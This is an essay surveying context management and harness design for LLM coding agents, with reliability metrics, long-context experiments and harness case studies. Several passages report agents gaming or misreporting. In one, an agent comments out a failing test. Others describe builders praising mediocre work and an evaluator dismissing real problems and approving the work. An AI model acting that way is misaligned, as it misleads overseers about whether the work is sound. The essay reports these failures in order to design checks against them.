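# Context management and harness design as ways to make language models reliable

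## What a language model reads and what a harness does

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets its weights, the very many numbers that determine what it produces, and most people who use a model cannot change them afterwards. They can still change how often it gets things right. One way is to control what the model reads. Another is to build software around it that plans, restricts, checks and retries. Both matter most for agents, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". (An LLM is a large language model. A tool is anything the model can use by writing a request for it, such as a web search or a command on a computer.)

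*Context* means all the text a model reads when producing its next output: instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages, tool results and its own past output. The *harness* is all the software around the model that turns it into an agent. Some papers call it a "scaffold". Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, gives the equation "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts everything that isn't the model as harness. Even plain chat needs a harness, because a model retains nothing from one call to the next, so a program has to store the conversation and send it again with every new message.

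*Context management* is the part of the harness that determines what enters the context, what stays, and what is shortened or removed. The *control structure* is the part that determines which calls happen, in what order, and with which tools, checks and retries.

### Three turns of a coding agent

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described the loop that most agents still run. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, the harness carries out the action, and the result (the "observation") goes back to the model, which reasons again. In their notation, the agent at step *t* picks its action on the basis of the context

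*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

that is, every observation *o* and every action *a* so far. Their new idea was to count a written thought as an action too. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. All it does is lengthen the context: *c*ₜ₊₁ is *c*ₜ with the thought added at the end. So a thought matters only because later steps read it.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, shows what this looks like in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file. If one turn is one call to the model plus whatever its tool requests bring back, the run goes roughly like this:

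- At turn one the context holds a system message, descriptions of the tools, general instructions, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and finally the user's request. The model's output is a bit of reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs it.
- At turn two the context holds all of that, word for word, followed by the reasoning, the request and the text of the README. The model edits the file and reports that it has added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture. (A real run would probably take several calls here, each adding its own output and results to the end.)
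- At turn three the context holds everything from turn two, then the edit, the report and the user's reply, which is that the diagram is missing the bike shed.

Each prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, as Bolin points out. Suppose that, unlike in Bolin's example, the reasoning at turn one included a wrong guess that the project has a client and a server, when it is a single program with no server. At turn two the model reads the guess along with the README. At turn three it reads the guess again, along with a diagram and a report based on it. The loop has no step that removes the guess, and in a run of *n* turns the model reads its first output *n* − 1 times. The guess may bias what the model writes next. Such biasing of later output by wrong, premature or irrelevant material already in the context is called *context contamination*, though some authors say "poisoning" or "pollution".

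Leaving old text alone also saves computation. Sending the whole history with each call makes the total amount of data sent grow with the square of the number of calls. The provider can reuse its computation from the previous call, but only for the opening stretch of text that is identical in both. If an early line changes, the provider must recompute everything after it. So when the working folder changes in the middle of a conversation, Codex adds a message with the new folder and leaves the old message where it was. The context of a long run therefore tends to contain outdated statements along with the later ones that replace them.

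### Ways to change the context and the calls

The *context window* limits how long the history can grow. It is the largest context that a model, or an experimenter's budget, allows, counted in tokens (word pieces), and it includes both the model's input and its output. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with budgets of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. In their plainest setting, a run stopped with an error when its history outgrew the budget, which is called *overflow*.

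The simplest remedy is *elision*, which replaces an old tool result with a short stub. Fan and colleagues always keep the task description and at least the last two turns word for word, and elide only what comes between them. In one variant, the harness saves the original result and gives the model a tool to retrieve it. Anthropic considers this kind of clearing one of the safest and lightest ways to shrink a context, on the grounds that an agent seldom needs to see a raw result from far back in its history. But elision removes only tool results and leaves the model's own words in place. In the README example, it would keep the model's wrong guess while removing the file contents that might have corrected it.

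*Compaction* replaces older parts of the context with a summary written by a model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the model to summarize the message history and keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Codex compacts automatically once the history passes a set length, and part of the result is an encrypted item that users can't read. Anthropic warns that a summary that removes too much can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. A summary may also omit a tentative wrong guess or restate it as fact.

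An agent can also keep *external notes* in a file outside the context and reread them later. In Anthropic's example, a Claude model playing Pokémon kept tallies and maps over thousands of game steps. After each context reset, it read its notes and continued from there.

A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts, with a fresh context, to do one piece of the work. It may use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens. *Skill Issue* (Kyle, 2026), a guide to configuring coding agents from the company HumanLayer, says that the parent agent sees only the prompt it wrote for the subagent and the final result, not the tool calls in between.

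*Planners* and *checkers* are control structure, but they also affect what the model reads. The planner that Fan and colleagues built asks the model for a plan before it acts, gives it a tool for updating the plan, and appends the current version to its input at every turn. Checkers vary more. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) divides what a developer can add to an agent into guides, which steer it before it acts, and sensors, which observe what it did and help it correct itself. Some sensors are ordinary programs, such as tests and linters (programs that flag suspicious code), which are fast and give dependable results. Others are language models that review the work, which can judge its meaning but cost more and are less consistent.

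After each edit to a Python file, Fan and colleagues' harness checks for syntax errors and undefined names and adds any it finds to the tool result. It also counts consecutive identical calls, and past a certain number it inserts a reminder to try something else. Yao and colleagues had earlier found that their agent often repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. Kyle describes a stricter check, a script that runs whenever the agent is about to finish. If the code fails, the errors go back to the model and the agent has to keep working.

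Sorted by what they change, these methods look like this:

| Method | What the model reads | Which calls happen |
|---|---|---|
| Elision | Stubs in place of old tool results | No change |
| Compaction | A summary in place of older history | One extra call, to write the summary |
| External notes | Notes from before the history was cut | Extra calls to write and read them |
| Subagent | A short report for the parent, a fresh context for the subagent | A whole second loop |
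| Planner | The current plan, at every turn | Extra calls to update the plan |
| Checker that reports errors | The error messages | The check itself, then further attempts at a fix |
| Checker that only accepts the work or restarts from the original context | No change | Possibly a whole new attempt |
| Limit on the number of steps | No change | The run may end early |

Elision changes only the context, and compaction changes almost nothing else. Only the controls in the last two rows deal purely with calls, and they are crude. I don't think this pattern comes from the choice of controls listed, because with the weights fixed, a harness can influence the model's next decision only through the text it supplies. Any control meant to teach the model something therefore has to go through the context.

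The overlap between context and harness makes them hard to compare, and subagents are the hardest case. Suppose a team adds subagents and its agent solves more tasks. The cause may be the parent's cleaner context, the extra model calls, or the parent having to write out a clear question before any searching starts. The team could test this by running the same subagents and pasting their full transcripts into the parent's context. If the gain disappears, the clean context was responsible. Few comparisons are that careful, though some researchers say which changes they combined. When Fan and colleagues switch planning off, they remove the instructions, the reminder, the appended plan and the tool at once, and they say that their result covers this particular device and not planning in general.

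### Two usages

The vocabulary is very new. *Fragments* (2026), a set of notes from a retreat on the future of software development, reports that nobody at a similar retreat early in the year had heard of "harness engineering", but by July it had its own session.

Some writers count context management as part of harness design. Fan and colleagues treat it as one component, alongside planning and the choice of tools. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists five kinds of harness mechanism: planning, memory and context engineering, tool use, control, and optimisation. Trivedy gives context the largest share, calling today's harnesses "largely delivery mechanisms for good context engineering".

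The other usage treats the harness and the context as separate things. In Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, Harrison Chase, the chief executive of LangChain, names the harness, the model and the context as three parts of an agent. *Three Evolutions of Agent Engineering*, a blog post, objects to treating harness engineering as the newest version of context engineering, because the two solve problems at different levels.

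A few people, including Kyle, instead consider harness engineering a subset of context engineering. Böckeler takes the same view in an interview, Software Engineering Radio's *Birgitta Boeckeler on Harness Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), because guides and sensors both work by giving the model information.

Whether to treat context management as part of the harness or the harness as part of context management is partly a matter of taste, but the choice affects how to read a result. Under the first usage, someone can correctly report that a new harness raised a score when they may have changed only the text that the model reads. The sections below follow the first usage, because the code that trims a history is plainly part of the software around the model, and they specify which part varied in each case.

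### Measuring reliability

The usual measure is the *success rate*, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly on one try, as judged by the benchmark's own test. It doesn't measure whether the agent solves the same tasks each time. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest has a success rate of 50%, and so does an agent that has an even chance on every task. The first is much easier to work with, since its user can learn which tasks to give it.

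*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* tries at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. This measure distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. An agent that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest has a pass^8 of 50%. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every try at every task has a pass^8 of 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. It suits programming tasks with good tests, where a harness can discard the failures. It is much less useful for refunds, where a wrong attempt has already moved the money.

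The gap can be large. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when the benchmark came out, succeeded on 61% of the retail tasks on one try and on 25% in all eight, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). More recently, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 tries at each:

| Model | One try | All 20 tries |
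|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate on a single try, but their rates of succeeding on all 20 tries differ by 29 percentage points. Kimi-K3 succeeds at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, so it can do nearly all of them but does few dependably. Li and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, tools and checks, so the difference comes from the models. In most other settings, a score depends on both the model and the harness.

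Reliability involves more than repeatability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide it into four parts: consistency across runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (a limit on how bad failures are). Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their scores need to be read alongside the success rate, because an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score on their measure of consistent outcomes.

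### How small error rates add up

Long tasks make all of this harder. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the arithmetic. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. Then the chance that it gets through *t* steps is *p*ᵗ. To find the length at which success falls to some level *s*, set *p*ᵗ = *s* and solve for *t*:

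*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*), rounded up to a whole step.

For *s* = 0.5, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives 69 steps, 0.995 gives 139 and 0.999 gives 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that an agent can finish half the time. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it multiplies that length by ten. Tasks must be much shorter if the agent has to succeed more often. At 0.99 per step, success drops below 90% by the eleventh step.

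The formula assumes that *p* stays the same throughout, that each step's outcome is independent of the others, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues offer it as an illustration and say that real models depart from these assumptions.

The assumptions are still useful because they show where each kind of intervention could help. A better model starts with a higher *p*. A checker that catches mistakes in time for the agent to fix them relaxes the second assumption, that one error ruins the run. Context management matters for the first assumption, that *p* stays constant. If a model errs more often when its context contains its own earlier errors, which is called *self-conditioning*, then *p* falls during the run and the chance of completing a long task falls below *p*ᵗ. Later sections examine whether *p* stays constant.

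## The view that controlling the context matters most

At the end of 2024 many developers expected that they would soon no longer have to choose what a model reads. The usual context window was about 128,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 1.5 had reached a million, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout would soon offer ten million. Drew Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, recalls the plan of the time as putting everything in the context and letting the model sort it out. (Breunig writes about AI and is editing a handbook on context engineering.)

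The plan worked poorly for agents. In June 2025 a Hacker News user called Workaccount2 complained that models "poison their own context" and proposed the name *context rot* for the way output gets worse as the context grows, especially when it fills with distractions and dead ends. The user worked around the problem by compacting the context by hand. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, reposted the comment.

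The same year, *context engineering* became a popular name for the work of preventing such problems. Anthropic presents it as the successor to prompt engineering. A developer can write a prompt once, but a person or program has to choose an agent's context again at every turn.

### The argument

A model with fixed weights has only its context to work from, and irrelevant or wrong text there changes the output. The most direct way to improve the output is therefore to choose what goes into the context. Anthropic describes the goal as finding "the smallest possible set of high-signal tokens" that makes the desired outcome likely. Breunig, whom Willison quotes in *How to Fix Your Context*, writes that "context is not free" because every token influences what the model does.

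The claim that extra text does harm needs the most support, and Anthropic gives two reasons for it. A transformer, the design behind these models, relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and the model becomes less able to capture them all as *n* grows. Models also train mostly on shorter texts, so they get less training on relations across long ones. Anthropic concludes that a model has an "attention budget" that each new token partly uses up.

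The formula for attention suggests that some tokens use up far more than others. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share of attention that goes to the relevant piece of text as

*a* = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)),

where *s* is the score of the relevant piece and the *s*ⱼ are the scores of everything else. Suppose each irrelevant token scores 12 below the relevant one. Then 32,000 of them still leave it with about 84% of the attention. A single rival with an equal score leaves it with 50%. On this account a few misleading sentences could do more damage than a whole book of unrelated text.

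Anthropic's practical advice fits either worry. The company recommends giving the agent few tools with little overlap, reasoning that if a human engineer can't tell which tool applies, the agent can't either. It also recommends a handful of typical examples over a long list of edge cases, and suggests giving the agent file paths and links so it can load the contents when needed. Anthropic adds that "minimal" doesn't have to mean short, because the agent still needs enough information to do the job.

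Breunig expects this to stay difficult however good models get, because people struggle to give clear and consistent instructions even to human colleagues, who are as intelligent as they are.

### Breunig's four failure modes

In June 2025 Breunig, in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, sorted the ways a context can go wrong into four:

- *Poisoning*: an error gets into the context and the model keeps referring back to it. The Pokémon case below is Breunig's favourite example.
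- *Distraction*: the context grows so long that the model relies on it too much and neglects what it learned in training. Once its context had grown well past 100,000 tokens, Google's Pokémon agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. (Google's researchers called this observation anecdotal.)
- *Confusion*: the model uses superfluous material and gives a worse answer. A compressed version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B failed a query when it had descriptions of 46 tools and succeeded when it had 19, although both sets fit easily in its window.
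- *Clash*: parts of the context contradict each other. When researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce split benchmark prompts into several messages, scores fell by 39% on average. The loss is 33% in newer models, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

Breunig's categories overlap. In the clash example, the conflicting material is the model's own premature answers, which would fit the definition of poisoning just as well, and Breunig uses the word "confusion" to explain it. The list is probably more useful for debugging agents than as a theory of why they fail.

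Only distraction depends on the length of the context. *Why short context fails*, a lesson in an online course, points out that poisoning, confusion and clash can all happen at lengths well within what a model can handle. Keeping contexts short therefore doesn't remove the need to manage what is in them.

### Gemini and the tea

In the original *Pokémon Red* and *Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the originals. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Blue*. At several points the model planned to fetch the tea, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

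A developer named Zhang built the harness. It kept the agent's actions in the context, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. It also kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, and several smaller ones. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context, criticized the play and tried to point out hallucinations.

A false belief could therefore end up in both the goals and the summaries. Google's researchers called this "context poisoning" and found that it could take a very long time to undo. In one case the agent planned to walk into a house and out again, hoping a guard would move. The second Gemini was supposed to catch such mistakes, but it sometimes caused the agent to fixate.

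For the next run, the prompt instructed the model to play as someone completely new to the game and to disregard prior knowledge of events and item locations. This worked at least partly, and the agent avoided several hallucinations from other games. But the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge at a few critical places.

The case supports the context view less clearly than Breunig's retelling implies. The idea of the tea came from the model's weights, which held knowledge of both the remakes and the original game. Clearing the goals and summaries would have removed the stored error, but the model could have produced it again, and the tea's appearance "at several points" suggests that it may have. Adding an instruction helped, and although that is a change to the context, it made the context longer. Nobody replayed the same stretch of the game with the false goals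 deleted, so it's unclear how many of the lost hours were due to the stored text.

With the same harness, the choice of Gemini model strongly affected progress. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even simple paths.

### The length experiments of 2025

In July 2025 the retrieval company Chroma tested the complaint about context rot experimentally. Longer tasks are usually harder too, so Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) kept the task the same and varied only the amount of surrounding text, across 18 models. In the main test, Chroma placed a sentence containing, for example, a classmate's best writing advice among essays or research papers, then asked the model a question about it. Chroma used eight lengths of text and eleven positions for the sentence.

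Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question had less meaning in common with the sentence that answered it, even though the better models could answer those questions in a short context. Adding one distractor, such as a sentence about the best advice from a professor when the question asked about a classmate, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. All 18 models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays, a result for which Chroma had no explanation.

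A more realistic test used 306 questions about old chat histories. Models did much better with about 300 tokens of relevant conversation than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. The gap reflects more than length, because models given the full history also had to find the relevant passages among some misleading ones. It is still a fair measure of how much good selection could help. Chroma has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells retrieval software, which does the selecting.

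Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out that models do worse on long inputs only because they fail to find the right passage. They split short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming into evidence and question, and put padding between the two. Separately, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as in the short version, but its accuracy at solving the problems was 24.2% lower than in the short version. Across all the tasks, performance fell by 13.9% to 85%.

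They then tried to make the padding harmless, first by replacing the essays with blank space. The two small open models' accuracy still fell by at least 7% at 30,000 tokens, and Llama's fell by 48% on a task that only required adding three numbers. Next they *masked* the padding, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, while the position numbers still counted the hidden tokens. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points.

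The larger commercial models of the time were less affected. With blank padding, GPT-4o lost about 7 points on school mathematics and nothing on the addition task, and Gemini 2.0 improved on school mathematics. Claude appears to have lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but the published table has identical figures for Claude on two other tasks. This looks like a copying error, so Claude's results may be unreliable.

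Du and colleagues also tried a remedy in which one call copies out the relevant evidence and a second call solves the problem with only that evidence in its context. On mathematics problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, the other small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. The weights were the same and the second call had a shorter context, so this is good evidence that context management can help a lot. The extra call may account for some of the gain, since the method also added 5.6 points when there was no padding.

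### Retests in 2026

Liu repeated the masking experiment in November 2026 and added the control that it lacked, which was ordinary neutral text left visible. In the recall task, the model had to report a code from a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." The filler was random numbers, random words, one repeated sentence, or statements in the same form as the answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model:

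| What surrounds the relevant text | Recalling a code, 32,000 tokens | Multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, visible | 96–99% | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 48–54% | 53.9% |
| Blank space | Not tested | 36.0% |
| Statements in the same form as the answer | 11–21% (8,000 to 32,000 tokens) | Not tested |

Without any filler, the model got 59.1% of the multiple-choice questions right. Visible neutral text therefore barely hurt performance in either task, while masking the same text hurt it a lot. Liu attributes this to the long gaps that masking creates in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training. If so, the masked results of Du and colleagues measure the effect of a strange input and are weak evidence about length. Blank space may have the same problem, since thousands of blanks in a row are presumably rare in training too. But length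 may still hurt reasoning, because Du and colleagues also found large losses with ordinary essays at 30,000 tokens, and Liu didn't test reasoning with visible text beyond 4,096.

Nearly all the accuracy loss in the bottom row of the table came from contradictions, so the row isn't strong evidence that similar text is harmful in itself. The filler statements used nouns picked at random from a list of 51, so some statements gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy across five small models was 97% to 100% without a contradiction and 25% to 52% with at least one. Nothing in the setup marks which code is right, so even a perfect model could only guess. Statements that shared only the form of the answer made almost no difference.

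Larger and newer models still lose accuracy in long contexts, though by very different amounts. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Including the lengths above 128,000 lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Retrieval was among the abilities that fell most. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85 to 50, while its score for learning from examples in the prompt stayed at 98. Some of the tasks get harder as they get longer, so length does not explain all of the loss. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median loss of 10.4 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens across 26 models, one of which lost nothing.

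Several other experiments separate length from difficulty:

- *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) more than doubled the length of its inputs with repeated sentences about grass and sky. Success rates stayed broadly similar.
- *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, and that every model's performance collapsed as the tasks got harder.
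- *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) moved logic questions from contexts of about 130 tokens to shared contexts of about 2,600. Accuracy on the simplest questions fell from 99% to 86%, and both length and the depth of the proof had an effect.
- *ProgramDistill* (2026) looked at coding agents on tasks that need several dependent repairs. Deeper tasks went worse even among runs with similar context lengths, so a long context can't fully explain why agents fail at long tasks.

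*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that irrelevant text makes models reason less, which may explain how it harms their reasoning. A few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts halved it. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems, which might be why simple recall tests show so little harm.

Under Anthropic's formula, a context should be both small and high in signal, and the 2026 evidence supports high signal more strongly than small size. Contradictions hurt performance even in short contexts. The harm from neutral text seems to range from none in simple recall to substantial in hard reasoning, and it depends heavily on the model. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the losses may well be smaller now.

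### Where the argument proves too much

A harness can improve results without changing the text in any given call. So even if the points above are right and selecting text is the best way to improve a single call, it doesn't follow that context matters most for reliability.

Voting is the simplest example. Say a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. The harness asks three times, with exactly the same context, and takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

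0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

External tests can improve reliability more. A model that writes a working program in 60% of attempts will succeed within three attempts 93.6% of the time (1 − 0.4³), if the test catches every failure and the harness discards each one and restarts from the original context. Permission limits can prevent some failures without a second model call. If an agent can't write outside its own folder, it can't delete the user's other files, whatever it has read.

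A defender of the context view could answer that these methods depend on the quality of each call, which is partly true. Voting makes results worse when the model is usually wrong, and errors aren't independent when every call reads the same false statement. The second Gemini in the Pokémon harness read the same context as the first and sometimes added to its errors. An ordinary program that runs the code avoids this problem because it never reads the model's context.

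The argument also doesn't establish that context is the largest influence, just that it is the only channel when the weights are held fixed. By the same reasoning, if the context were held fixed, only the weights would matter. Neither conclusion helps a developer predict where the next improvement will come from. The introduction to Chroma's interview *Drew Breunig on the Origins of Context Engineering* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the biggest gains often come from better context management rather than from the base model alone. Supporting that claim would require changing the context and the model separately and comparing the gains.

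*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) instead presents the quality of an agent's context as an independent leading indicator of its reliability, which could help teams spot weak agents early. But a team that writes careful instructions probably also writes careful tests, so good context can predict reliability without causing it.

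## The view that the harness matters most

People who think the harness matters most generally agree that good context makes errors rarer, but they worry more about the errors that still happen. An instruction only makes the right behaviour more likely, so in their view a reliable agent also needs tests to catch its mistakes, permissions to block the worst ones, and a way to recover.

The formula *p*ᵗ, for an agent that gets each of *t* steps right with probability *p*, can show what this might be worth. Suppose checks catch a share *c* of the errors and the agent fixes every error they catch. Its chance of completing the task becomes

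(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))ᵗ.

With some made-up numbers, a task of 100 steps goes like this:

| Setup | Uncorrected errors per step | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1% | 37% |
| Better context halves the errors | 0.5% | 61% |
| Checks catch 80% of the errors | 0.2% | 82% |
| Both | 0.1% | 90% |

The effects of the two kinds of help multiply, so nobody has to choose between them. But the last row is probably optimistic, because an instruction and a check often target the same mistake. Only better context or a better model will reduce errors that no check can detect.

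### Guides and sensors

Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* states this view most neatly, by dividing controls into guides, which apply before the agent acts, and sensors, which apply afterwards. Böckeler argues that both are necessary, because an agent with only sensors keeps repeating the same mistakes and a team with only guides never finds out whether its rules worked.

In the Software Engineering Radio interview, Böckeler describes a sensor from a TypeScript project, a linter rule that limits the length of functions. The usual message is only that a function is too long. Böckeler added an instruction to consider splitting the function, and permission to raise the limit for that function if the agent judges its length acceptable. The linter runs again after the agent makes its change, and Böckeler can later review every limit the agent raised. Sensors of this kind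 fired often even with powerful models.

Guides can be ordinary programs too. A codemod, which rewrites code in bulk, might do 80% or 90% of a version upgrade and leave the rest, which needs some understanding of the code, to the model.

According to Böckeler, sensors that are ordinary programs reliably catch duplicate code, missing test coverage and style violations, and model-based reviewers catch some subtler problems. Neither kind reliably catches a misdiagnosed bug or a misunderstood instruction. Most teams that give their agents a lot of freedom rely on AI-written tests and some manual testing to check whether an application does what it should, and Böckeler doesn't think this is good enough yet. So *c* may be high for tidiness but much lower for correctness, which is what a success rate measures.

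### Turning mistakes into rules

The engineer Addy Osmani makes the boldest claim for harnesses in *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), writing that a decent model in a great harness "beats a great model with a bad harness". Osmani recommends treating every mistake as permanent information. For example, if an agent comments out a failing test and Osmani merges the change by accident, Osmani adds a line to the agent's instructions, a script that searches every change for disabled tests, and an instruction for the reviewing subagent to reject them.

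Osmani separates telling an agent to do something, as a prompt does, from enforcing it with *hooks*. These are scripts that run at fixed points, such as before a command or after an edit, and they can block destructive commands. Osmani supports the general claim mostly with personal experience, though, along with the LangChain result below.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the largest case, a team at OpenAI that wrote no code by hand. The team began with an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later, Codex had produced about a million lines of code, the team had merged roughly 1,500 changes, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

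Progress was slow at first because, in Lopopolo's words, "the environment was underspecified". When Codex failed, the engineers asked which tool or rule was missing and had Codex add it. They restricted which layers of the code could depend on which others, and enforced the restrictions with linters and tests whose error messages explained how to fix the violation.

Codex also copied bad patterns that were already in the repository. This resembles context contamination, but clearing the conversation history would not have fixed it, because the bad patterns were in files and entered the context again whenever an agent read them. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Later they wrote their principles into the repository and had agents search for violations and propose fixes.

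The project is good evidence that a team can work this way, but weaker evidence of how much the harness contributed, because no second team built the same product with the same model and fewer controls. OpenAI also sells Codex, so it has a commercial interest in the project looking successful. Lopopolo cautions against expecting the same results without a similar investment, and doesn't know how coherent the code will remain over several years.

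Lopopolo also agrees with much of the context view. The team first tried one big instruction file, which crowded out the task and went out of date, so they replaced it with a map of about 100 lines that points to other documents. In the talk *Harness Engineering*, Lopopolo says the harness's essential job is to deliver context just in time. For example, an agent can experiment freely with a user interface, and it sees the rules for structuring that interface only after its work fails a check. In the repository *harness-engineering*, Lopopolo likewise takes the model and the coding agent as given and names context and tools as the two things to improve. The disagreement with the context view is therefore narrower than the slogans suggest, and much of it is about whether to state a rule at the start or have a program raise it once the agent breaks it.

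### Anthropic's application builder

In March 2026 Anthropic described a harness for building whole applications over several hours without human help. It was meant to fix two problems. The first was that agents lost coherence as their context filled, and some models showed "context anxiety", finishing early as they approached what they took to be their context limit. The second was that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre.

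The harness had three agents:

- The *planner* turned a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The engineer who designed the harness told it to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in the specification would carry over into everything built from it.
- The *builder* (Anthropic's term is "generator") implemented one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.
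- The *evaluator* used a browser tool to click through the running application as a user would. It also tested the database and the program's interfaces. It graded each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a threshold, the sprint failed and the builder received a detailed critique.

The agents communicated through files. Before each sprint, the builder proposed what it would make and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. One of these "sprint contracts", for a level editor, had 27 criteria.

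A separate evaluator is still a language model, and Anthropic found that it too tended to grade generously. In early runs it identified real problems, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its grades were reasonable, but found this much easier than making the builder critical of its own work. This evaluator could also check whether the application worked, while the second Gemini in the Pokémon harness had only the first one's context.

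The engineer compared the full harness with a single agent by having each build a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the games didn't respond to the player's input. The harness's planner expanded the request to 16 features over ten sprints, and the engineer could play the resulting game, though one wall was impossible to jump over. The harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent.

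Someone with that budget could instead have run the single agent twenty times and kept the best program. If each run had only a 15% chance of producing a working game, twenty independent runs would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.85²⁰). An evaluator, human or automated, would still have to find the working one. The published comparison also covers only one request, and the person who built the harness judged the results.

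An earlier test on web page design suggests that part of the benefit came from the written criteria alone. The engineer gave the builder and the evaluator the same criteria, which penalized generic designs. The first pages, made before any feedback from the evaluator, were already noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. Scores then generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, although the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one.

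The harness became simpler as models improved. An older version, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, needed *context resets*, in which a fresh agent takes over with only a handoff file. Compaction wasn't enough, because the same agent continued and could still become "anxious". Opus 4.5 mostly lacked this tendency, so the engineer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of the run, but kept the planner because the builder made applications with fewer features without it.

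The simplified harness then built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The builder worked coherently for more than two of those hours. The evaluator still found important gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button toggled without recording anything. The two published builds differed in model, harness and requested application, so comparing them doesn't show how much the sprints had contributed. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. Those who argue that better models make such parts unnecessary start from the same observation.

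### The same model in different harnesses

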